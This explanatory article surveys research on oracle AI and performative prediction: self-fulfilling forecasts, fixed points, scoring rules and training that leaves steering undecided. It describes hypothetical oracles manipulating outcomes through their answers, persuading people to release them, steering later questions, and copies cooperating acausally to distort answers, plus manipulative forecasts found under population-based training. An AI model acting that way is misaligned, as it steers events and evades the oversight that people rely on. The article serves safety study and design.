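# Underspecification of oracle AI: what training leaves undecided when predictions change outcomes

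## Oracle AI and predictions that change what they predict

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions or makes predictions. AI safety researchers have studied the idea since at least the early 2010s as a way to get useful work out of a very capable system without letting it act in the world. But people act on its answers, which can change the outcomes it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money, while a forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam by prompting drivers to avoid the road. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein on the forum LessWrong, explains why this matters for machine learning. If an oracle learns from records of the past, those records include no cases in which its own answer changed the outcome, so they don't determine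 how it will answer once its answers can affect what happens.

### Why a system that only answers seemed safer

The oracle proposal grew out of a worry, set out in *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012), that machine intelligence could surpass the human level and that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that may be flawed. Nobody has found a general way to get the goals right, but a flawed goal can do less damage in a system whose only output is an answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that an oracle could be safer because it makes forecasts but does not pursue goals on its own, and that it could still be useful for many purposes. Hudson and Treutlein count generative models, the family that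 includes today's large language models, as a kind of oracle, so the idea also applies to systems that were not built specifically for forecasting.

Even the 2012 paper found that this narrow approach presented considerable challenges. The main one, according to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), is that even a perfectly contained system can affect the outside world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled the worst case, in which at least one possible output would eventually persuade people to release the system, and release brings the highest reward. A system that maximises reward then picks that output.

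One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two remedies is to limit the oracle to a short list of answers, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". This makes it very hard for the oracle to send a persuasive message. But they acknowledged that an answer can still change the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a stock will rise may prompt investors to bid up the price. They advised users to ask such an oracle mainly questions whose answers stay the same whether or not anyone hears them. The worst questions, in their view, are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

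### Forecasts that act on their subject

Hudson and Treutlein also use the stock market as their main example. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy because of the prediction and prices do rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either prediction turns out accurate, so the oracle can make either one without lying. Their smaller, real-life example is online prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high probability suggests that the person is desirable and a low one hints at a hidden flaw, and either may affect whether anybody gets in touch.

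A prediction can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to the route and fill it. A prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, finds that such predictions occur wherever a model's output concerns people, and notes that influence is sometimes the purpose. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk of disease, for example, hopes to prevent the disease. Influence is therefore not in itself a defect in a forecast, but it is a problem for oracle AI because the safety case assumed that the system would not steer events.

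### Scoring a forecast

To reward a forecaster for accuracy, one needs a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score is

S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)².

A forecaster who announces 100% scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it fails to. Now suppose the event has probability q, and that nothing the forecaster announces can change q. The expected score is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

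q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. The figures for an event with a true probability of 70% are as follows.

| Announced probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
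| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Under this rule, an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and exaggeration lowers that score as much as the same amount of excess caution. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the unique best choice, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Another example is the logarithmic score, which awards log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, so strictly proper scoring is already common practice and a natural objective for an oracle.

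The proviso matters because the calculation above treated q as fixed, whereas in the stock-market case q changes when p does. The last term, q(1 − q), then changes too. It measures how uncertain the event is, and is highest when q is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. A forecaster whose predictions influence the event can change that uncertainty, which an ordinary weather forecaster cannot do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, a second way to be good at prediction alongside the familiar one, learning.

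### Response functions and fixed points

A response function f can represent this influence by mapping the announced probability p to f(p), the probability of the event after the announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat f(p) as the forecaster's own belief after the announcement, which is equivalent if the forecaster is well informed. The function is flat for an eclipse, which forecasts don't affect. It slopes upward for the trusted market oracle and downward for the traffic service.

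A prediction p is a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prediction, if it is accurate once announced. This means that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability that results from announcing p. Economists argued over whether such predictions exist long before anyone proposed oracle AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative and widely known forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle as long as f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the proof is simple. Plot f(p) against p on a square and draw the diagonal where the two are equal. At p = 0 the curve cannot lie below the diagonal, since no probability is negative, and at p = 1 it cannot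 lie above, since no probability exceeds 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, and the prediction at that point is accurate once announced.

If f has a jump, it may have no fixed point. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road when the traffic service puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it when the figure is lower. Any figure below 50% then causes a jam and any other figure leaves the road empty, so no forecast is accurate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) handles such cases by letting the forecaster randomise. The traffic service might toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, and the road would jam about half the time. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, across a chosen set of statistical checks, however irregular the response to the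 forecasts. This is weaker than the accuracy of a fixed point, since a jam still follows every announcement of 49%, and how much weaker depends on which checks the designer chooses.

More often, there are too many fixed points. Hudson and Treutlein give an example with two. If the oracle announces an 80% chance of some outcome A, the chance of A becomes 80%, and if it announces 30%, the chance becomes 30%. Over a hundred repetitions, A would happen about 80 times after the first announcement and about 30 times after the second. Both forecasts would be accurate, so an instruction to be accurate does not determine which one the oracle should announce. An instruction to maximise the expected score favours the 80% forecast, because an 80% event is less uncertain than a 30% event and the quadratic score therefore averages 0.84 instead of 0.79. An oracle that only reports the probability it calculates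 would need some other tiebreaker.

How much can hang on the choice is plainer in a case that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts are accurate once announced. Any other forecast is at least slightly off. Announcing 50%, for instance, makes the real probability about 48%. The bank will probably survive under one accurate forecast and probably fail under another.

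An accurate forecast can be nearly worthless. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every calibration check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the simplest example, f(p) = p, so announcing any probability makes it the true one. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right but leaves the event a coin toss, while a forecast of 100% is equally right and makes the event certain.

Fixed points, where p = f(p), are still desirable. If the announced prediction p may be far from f(p), a reader can conclude nothing useful from it, so Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They grant that a superhuman oracle should ideally not consider its influence at all, a property Hudson and Treutlein named consequence-blindness.

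### Where the argument came from

Two groups of researchers arrived at the problem separately. In AI safety, Armstrong and O'Rourke made it explicit in 2017, and one of their remedies was an oracle that answers as though nobody would read the answer. In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) observed in *Performative Prediction* that supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, had neglected the effect of predictions on their targets. Practitioners saw this effect only as a shift in the data after they deployed a model, and they routinely responded by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues provided a mathematical framework and defined a model as performatively stable if it remains the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. For an oracle scored by a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

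Hudson and Treutlein wrote their post in early 2023 as part of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with established mentors. Evan Hubinger mentored both, and Leo Gao also mentored Hudson. They learned of the machine-learning work only while their own was under way, and in a follow-up post of 28 January 2023, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, they thank Alexander Pan for pointing it out. In the scoring-rule paper, published that May with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, they presented their setting as a special case of performative prediction. The machine-learning researchers take a measure of error as given and try to minimise it, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues ask which measure would get honest answers from the forecaster.

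### Two sources of underspecification

Underspecification occurs when several policies fit the training data equally well but act differently in use. A policy is a rule that assigns an answer to each question. Underspecification also occurs in systems other than oracles, such as reward models, which grade a language model's outputs by how well they suit human preferences. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues found that reward models that perform alike on familiar data can perform differently on new data. For an oracle whose answers have consequences, underspecification has two sources, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

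One source of underspecification is the world itself. When f has several fixed points, several answers are accurate, and further knowledge does not narrow them down. Even with a complete and correct copy of the bank-run function, the newspaper's AI would have three figures to choose from, each of which would come true if predicted. Hudson and Treutlein write that the oracle would ideally pick the one that is better for humanity. But someone would then have to specify what is better for humanity, which is the task that building an oracle was meant to avoid.

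The other source is the training data. Hudson and Treutlein mainly consider an oracle that learns from a historical data set. Its outputs during training cannot change past events, such as the stock prices of 2015, so every training example has a flat response function. A model that takes full account of its influence and a model that ignores it can give the same answers to all such examples and earn the same score. Treutlein and Hudson note that a model may never learn to optimise outcomes through its predictions, because this skill brings no advantage on data the model cannot influence. However, training on such data does not penalise a model that has somehow acquired the skill.

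This second gap remains even where only one answer is accurate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance if nobody hears a forecast, and that announcing a probability p changes the chance to 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate announcement is then 60%. An oracle with a perfect record on historical data might announce 60%. It might also announce 50%, the correct figure for a world without the announcement, which would raise the chance to 55% and make the forecast wrong. The historical record fits both oracles, and so would a longer record of the same kind. Data from cases where the oracle's own announcements affected the outcome could distinguish the two, though in the bank-run case such data would still leave three accurate answers to choose from.

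## The argument: many predictors fit the same past data

Hudson and Treutlein want a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores its own influence. It would treat the rest of the world as constant, so only one answer would be correct and it would have no reason to steer events. To find out whether training on historical data would produce such an oracle, they compare several oracles that would score the same on past events but behave differently once people act on their answers. They also judge, with varying confidence, which behaviour to expect by default.

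### A "lonely" decision theory

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given beliefs about the world. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects and ignores anything the action indicates but does not cause. Hudson and Treutlein equate consequence-blindness with a "lonely" version of causal decision theory, which comes from an earlier forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. A lonely agent treats other agents' decisions, and its own later ones, as unaffected by its present choice. A forecast changes events through the people who read it, so an oracle that treats their decisions as fixed also treats the outcome as unaffected by its forecast.

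The agent still needs some assumption about what those people will do. In the lonely theory, it assigns fixed starting probabilities, called a prior, to its own possible actions and averages over them. In the earlier example, the event's probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5p once the oracle announces p. If the oracle assumes that readers will hear 50% on average, it calculates 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 and announces 55%, which makes the real chance 57.5%. If it assumes 40%, it announces 50%. Either way, the answer is unique and involves no steering, but it is slightly wrong and depends on the assumption. Hudson and Treutlein consider a similar substitution relatively safe, but leave open which prior to use.

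Loneliness has other drawbacks. A lonely agent cannot usefully ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that the request will make no difference. It also needs a model of the world that identifies which parts are agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism rather than an agent, the lonely agent leaves the causal link in place and the protection disappears. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a longer study that Hudson and Treutlein co-wrote, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) add that a prediction can affect outcomes through other AI systems that anticipate it, or by changing which questions people ask next. They doubt that anyone can control which decision theory a model learns, or that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor. Hudson and Treutlein thought full consequence-blindness was unlikely to arise by default and knew of no way to make it more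 likely.

### Predicting this world or another one

A factual oracle predicts what will happen, while a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer could not influence the outcome. The two make the same predictions about past events but differ once people read the answers, and Hudson and Treutlein say it is unclear which one training on historical data would produce.

A counterfactual oracle is not necessarily blind to consequences. Similarly, a person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is answering a question about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends in this one. A factual oracle could also be consequence-blind. It might have an accurate model of the computer it runs on without identifying that computer as itself. To predict the computer's output, it would have to predict a prediction of a prediction, and so on, and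 it might end up at a fixed point that it had not selected to serve any objective.

Armstrong's method for training a counterfactual oracle is to hide a small, random share of the model's answers until the events have happened, and to train the model only on those cases. Because the model is scored only when nobody saw its answer, it learns to predict as though nobody will see it. Unlike old records, these cases include questions where a visible answer would have changed the outcome. But the method is slow and expensive, and it wastes what the operators could have learned from the visible answers.

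Hiding an answer can also fail because people who get no answer to an important question are likely to ask again in different words. If the second answer is released and people react to it, the outcome used to score the hidden answer reflects their reaction to a nearly identical forecast. Training then rewards fixed points, which hiding the answer was meant to prevent.

Two counterfactual oracles can reach a fixed point even without such a leak. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each consult one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were secret but takes the other's published answer into account. If the response function is 0.3 + 0.5p and one oracle forecasts 50%, the other predicts 55%. The first then moves to 57.5%, the second to 58.75%, and both approach 60%, the fixed point. If the two forecasts agree when they settle, they must be at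 a fixed point, but the pair can also settle on different forecasts that are not fixed points, contrary to the post's claim. For example, if announcing p makes the probability 1 − p, one oracle can stay at 30% and the other at 70%, because each correctly predicts the effect of the other's forecast.

A single oracle can run into the same problem if it predicts a world in which it does not exist. People in that world still want an answer, so they build another oracle, and the first must predict what the second will answer. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the imagined world must be one where oracles cannot exist at all. They know of no way to train for this, and forecasts about a world so different from ours would often be useless. A commenter suggested a world where, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's answers. That world would be closer to ours, and people there would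 have no reason to build a second oracle.

One could also describe the imagined world to a language model and ask what happens there. Hubinger and colleagues explore this approach, treating the model as a predictor of whatever process collected its training text. They suggest describing a world where people had committed to ignore the predictor if a random number came out a certain way, and the number came out that way. But a model may take an improbable description as evidence of something sinister, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken control. Other AI systems in the described world might also anticipate the prediction and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the questions must be about worlds with no powerful AI systems. Asking only about the past would also help, although a model could still infer from its own existence how that past turned out.

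The fixed-point problem takes a purer form when a language model treats the text it is continuing as its own output, because any continuation then correctly predicts what it will write. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this anyway, since such a model would be useless, but they see no similar commercial reason to stop a model from taking account of its effect on the world. Past data also don't determine what source the model assumes for its data. It might assume that the data came from the actual process that gathered text from the internet, or it might consider any process that could have produced the same text, including a simulation. In the second case, a future AI system that ran many such simulations could influence the model's predictions today.

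### One question at a time or all of them

A myopic oracle chooses each prediction only to make that prediction accurate, whereas a non-myopic oracle also takes into account the accuracy of its other predictions. Both give the same answers on a fixed data set, because no answer can affect the next question. Once an oracle is in use, its answers can influence what people ask next, so the two may answer differently.

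A non-myopic oracle can gain by influencing which questions people ask later, and how it gains depends on how it adds up its results. If it maximises total accuracy, every further question can add to the total, so it benefits from answers that lead people to ask many easy questions quickly. Under the quadratic score, a single bad answer loses at most 1 point, while a thousand nearly certain questions add almost 1,000. If it minimises total error, further questions can only increase the total, so it benefits from answers that stop people from asking. Both objectives fit the training data perfectly. Counterfactual oracles have the same problem, since a distorted prediction about an imagined world can still change what people ask in the real one.

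A myopic oracle can still choose among several self-fulfilling answers to the same question. Hudson and Treutlein expect it to announce the first fixed point it finds or, if it finds several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. They see some protection in people's unwillingness to carry out a plan that is forecast to end badly for them. But this protection is incomplete, because an investor who hears that the market will fall does better by selling, even though the selling causes the fall. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried. They argue that if only forecasts that look good to readers can come true, the model has an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good, and people are poor judges of the distant future. According to the earlier post, a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. That limits the incentive to flatter readers, but an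 outcome that looks acceptable may still be bad.

### Reporting an estimate or maximising a score

An oracle can also fit the data either by reporting the probability it calculates or by announcing whichever prediction has the highest expected score. The two policies differ in cases like the earlier choice between 80% and 30%, where only the score-maximising oracle has a reason to prefer 80%.

Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting. Both policies have to estimate the probability, but the score-maximising policy must also work out which announcement would score best. On historical data that extra step always returns the original estimate, so a model that skips it gets the same result with less computation. This argument depends on training favouring the simpler calculation.

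Oracles can also differ in whether they aim for accuracy as judged when they make a forecast (foresight) or once the outcome is known (hindsight). Suppose an oracle has predicted that a company will fail, and a bank then asks it whether to lend to that company. An oracle that aims for accuracy in hindsight gains by discouraging the loan, because that makes the failure more likely. In historical data, an oracle's later answers can't change the outcomes it has already predicted, so both kinds perform equally well in training. Hudson and Treutlein consider foresight safer but don't know how to select for it.

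### Causal and acausal oracles

Copies of the same model tend to give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never communicate. A causal oracle ignores this correlation, whereas an acausal oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose.

Acausal reasoning can undo the benefit of myopia. Suppose that two copies of an oracle each answer one question, and that each maximizes only its own score. Distorting an answer lowers its score by 0.01 points but makes the other question easier, which raises the other score by 0.03. A causal oracle answers honestly, because distortion would only lower its own score. An acausal oracle distorts its answer, because if it does, its copy probably will too, for a net gain of 0.02. Both copies are still myopic, but they cooperate to manipulate the world. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely when an oracle predicts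 that it will be asked more questions before the first one resolves.

Past outcomes stay the same whatever the model predicts, which is the reason for hoping that training on them will produce a causal oracle. But a capable acausal oracle would detect that it had nothing to gain on those examples and would give the same answers as a causal one.

### Is the safe version the default?

One commenter on the post thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default, and found the long discussion of other decision rules confusing. Hudson replied that myopia was more likely than not under this kind of training, but that there was no gradient towards it. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters in ways that improve its score, and here myopic and non-myopic models already score the same. Hudson added that nobody could yet test for myopia or guarantee it, and that a myopic oracle with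 an acausal decision theory could still be dangerous.

Whether a model is myopic by default also depends on how it is trained. Another commenter said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can lead to non-myopic behaviour. The first commenter agreed that a network trained to imitate something non-myopic would probably not be myopic, but had in mind a system that only forecasts how a plan would turn out. The case for myopia by default is therefore stronger for a pure forecaster than for a language model trained with human feedback.

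Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its developers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Some other selection pressure, such as economic competition, favours models that exploit their influence.
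- A model trained only on historical data generalises in this way when its predictions start to matter, which is the possibility that the 2023 post examined.
- Developers create powerful models by a process that does not rely on gradients.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that selection pressure can favor manipulative forecasts. A model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast for each would be zero if forecasts had no effect on the numbers. But a forecast above 0.5 for the first number eliminated the random variation in the second at the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, and lowers the total error if it removes more than that from the second. Ordinary gradient training did not produce this behavior. Adding population-based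 training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, could lead to high rates of manipulative forecasts, even though the measure of error stayed the same.

In a second test, agents that were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward sometimes learned to give up some of it for later rewards. Krueger and colleagues prevented both failures by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Unlike training on old records, both tests let earlier outputs affect later results, so they are more relevant to an oracle whose developers keep whichever version performs best in use.

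### Training that never rewards consequences

Three years after the post, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described how one might train an oracle that does not choose its answers for their effects. The design, called Scientist AI and first proposed in 2025, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of records. The records distinguish measured facts from people's claims, so that the model learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The paper gives requirements and proofs for a system that nobody has fully built yet.

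The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers would bring about, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after release. A stricter, mathematical version concerns possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior. If these futures were swapped, training would have to proceed in the same way, with the predictors' answers swapped to match.

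Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The probability that it moves up equals whatever probability the oracle announces, if that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is a fixed point, so an oracle could push the number towards a target without being wrong. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat up and down symmetrically, so it cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides. The predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is a symmetrical target. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world contains.

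Training on past data does not reward the oracle for the consequences of its predictions, and that alone leaves its behaviour undecided when predictions change outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also train the predictor on questions about what would happen if the system announced a given probability. They suggest staging simple cases in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. The training data would then cover such cases, although the model would still have to generalise from staged examples to real ones.

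A separate program, not the predictor, chooses among fixed points. It queries the predictor about what would follow from each possible announcement and looks for forecasts that would still be accurate after release. In the bank-run example, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%. It then chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would presumably favour 10%. If no fixed point exists, it can pick the forecast that comes closest to being one. It also withholds any answer that would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far. Somebody still has to specify which outcomes are harmful.

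Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of the specified harm despite these checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand.

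The proof is short because it assumes that a finite C exists, and the result is reassuring only if C × R is small. The authors argue that it is, but neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For instance, if a chatbot's safety check had to fail 10,000 times, and each failure had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 failures would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a model that had learned to maximise its score could make all those errors by following a single rule. The argument therefore depends on C, and so on training not favouring such a rule, even by accident.

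The safety case also assumes that a predictor with ideal probabilities would be safe behind the same checks, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It applies to one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several would be safe together. It therefore does not solve the problem of two counterfactual oracles reaching a fixed point by reading each other's forecasts.

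## What is proved about the predictions that training rewards

Given a scoring rule and a response function, we can work out mathematically which forecasts would score best if developers trained an oracle on cases where its forecasts affected the outcome. If training credits the oracle for its effect on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate. Otherwise, training tends towards a fixed point, but only under certain conditions.

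### What a score rewards besides accuracy

Oesterheld and colleagues build on a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which gives the expected score under any strictly proper rule as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Here p is the announced probability and q the real one. G(p) is the expected score for announcing p when p is accurate. G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upward everywhere, and g(p) is its slope at p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. Announcing 90% when the real probability is 70% therefore has an expected score of 0.91 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.75. On the graph, this is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line never rises above the curve, so no announcement can have a higher expected score than G(q), which is the expected score for announcing q.

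When the forecast affects the outcome, f(p) replaces q. At a fixed point the second term is zero, so the expected score is G(p), and fixed points with higher G score higher. For a symmetric rule, which treats the event and its absence alike, G is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. A score-maximising oracle that must choose between two fixed points therefore picks the one further from 50%.

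Other rules can favour a particular outcome. Suppose the scorer uses the quadratic score but deducts one point whenever the event fails to happen. A forecaster without influence cannot affect the deduction, so the rule is still strictly proper. But G(p) is now p², which increases as p goes from 0% to 100%. Given fixed points at 10% and 40%, the ordinary quadratic score favours 10% (0.91 against 0.76), while the altered rule favours 40% (0.16 against 0.01). A designer cannot remove such preferences altogether, because a strictly convex curve can have the same height at no more than two points. No strictly proper rule therefore makes an oracle indifferent among three fixed points.

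### When the only accurate forecast does not score best

One might hope that a single fixed point would settle the matter. Take the response function

f(p) = 0.8 + 0.25(p − 0.8).

If the oracle announces 80%, the real chance becomes 80%, and no other forecast matches the chance it produces. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by a quarter of a point. When the oracle announces p and the real chance becomes f(p), its expected loss under the quadratic score is (p − f(p))² from inaccuracy plus f(p)(1 − f(p)) from the uncertainty of the event.

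| Announced | Real chance | Lost to inaccuracy | Lost to uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16000 | 0.84000 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.01266 | 0.13609 | 0.85125 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.02250 | 0.12750 | 0.85000 |

The expected score is 0.4 + 0.95p − 0.5p², which is highest at p = 95%. The oracle overstates the chance by 11.25 points because doing so makes the event more predictable, which raises the score more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

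The same thing happens in general. As p increases, the expected score changes at the rate

g′(p)[f(p) − p] + g(p)f′(p),

where g′ and f′ are the slopes of g and f. The first term pulls the forecast towards the real probability. The second is the reward for steering. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if the second is zero too. That requires either that a small change in the forecast would have no effect on the event, or that the fixed point sits exactly at the bottom of G, which for a symmetric rule is 50%. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if one draws a smooth response function at random, from a distribution that gives no single value or slope a positive probability, the best report is almost surely not a fixed point. The theorem covers only forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%, and its assumption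 about the distribution leaves out events such as eclipses, where f is flat and honesty is still optimal.

### How large the error can be

Setting the rate of change to zero also gives the size of the error, p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p). If L is the steepest slope of f, then the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × max |g/g′|.

The error is at most the oracle's influence multiplied by a number that depends only on the scoring rule. That number is 0.5 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score. With an influence of L = 0.25, as in the example, the error is at most 12.5 percentage points for the quadratic score and about 5.6 for the logarithmic score.

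The best report's distance from the fixed point can be much larger than its error. If L is below 1, the bound on that distance is the bound on the error divided by 1 − L, which grows without bound as L approaches 1. In a version of an example from the paper, announcing 80% or more makes the chance of the event 80%. For each point the forecast drops below 80%, the chance falls by 0.97 points, reaching 2.4% when the oracle announces 0%. The only fixed point is 80%, which scores 0.84 under the quadratic score, but the best report is 0%, which scores 0.976. That report makes a likely event very unlikely, yet checking the oracle's accuracy would reveal little wrong because the report is off by only 2.4 points.

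When there are two outcomes, a designer can shrink this limit by changing the rule. With the exponential rule g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as one likes. Keeping the error within one percentage point when L = 0.25 requires K = 25. The oracle in the example would then announce 81.3%, and the real chance would be 80.3%.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes misstatements very unevenly. With K = 25, the penalty for a given misstatement is about 270,000 times as large when the real probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model trained on such a rule may forecast much worse in the range where penalties are small. They also proved that any rule that guarantees a small error must have this unevenness, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

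With three outcomes, even extreme stakes cannot make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of a single event can only move up or down, and the exponential rule penalises errors in either direction heavily. With three outcomes, a forecast can also move sideways, along a contour of forecasts that would all earn the same score if accurate. The contours cannot bend sharply everywhere inside the triangle of possible forecasts, so on some stretch a small sideways error lowers the score only slightly. If that error also moves the real probabilities towards a region with higher scores, the gain outweighs the penalty. So for any given L, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can exclude, and when L is small this error is at least proportional to L.

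### Training that leaves out the effect on the outcome

With a stop-gradient, the trainer improves p while treating f(p) as a constant, then lets f(p) respond, and repeats. This removes the steering term and leaves only g′(p)[f(p) − p]. If g′(p) is positive, this is zero exactly when p = f(p), so the stable predictions are the fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson describe the process as a game between two parts of an oracle, in which one part matches the forecast to the current belief and the other updates the belief to take account of the forecast. The fixed points are the only places where neither part can do better by changing alone. If the part that sets the forecast instead moves first and anticipates the other's reply, the result is score maximisation again.

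The simplest such procedure is repeated retraining, which sets each new forecast to the probability that the last one produced. In the example with one fixed point, starting at 50% gives forecasts of 72.5%, 78.1%, 79.5% and so on, approaching 80%. The forecasts converge to the fixed point from any starting point if L is below 1. Otherwise, they still converge from starting points close enough to a fixed point where the slope of f is between −1 and 1.

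Retraining can also fail to settle. If f(p) = 1 − p and the first prediction is 30%, retraining alternates between 30% and 70% forever, although 50% is a fixed point. Gradient training with small steps settles at 50%, because it only needs the slope of f to be below 1, which allows steep downward slopes. If f has a jump, as in the earlier traffic example, there may be no fixed point. In that example, retraining alternates between 0% and 100% forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an almost identical case in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

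For models with many parameters, stable points can exist but be impractical to find. The standard guarantee for retraining requires ρ < 1, where ρ combines the strength of the model's influence with the shape of the loss and equals L for squared error. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. Finding a fixed point is far easier for a single yes-or-no question if f is continuous, because one can repeatedly halve the interval that must contain it.

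Developers would not normally know f(p). In online learning, the oracle announces p, one outcome y follows, and the trainer adjusts the oracle to improve S(p, y). For the quadratic score, the adjustment is proportional to y − p. Since y equals 1 with probability f(p), the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, just as with a stop-gradient. The trainer computes each adjustment with y held fixed, ignoring any effect of p on y. Under suitable conditions, such training therefore converges to fixed points without any special precaution.

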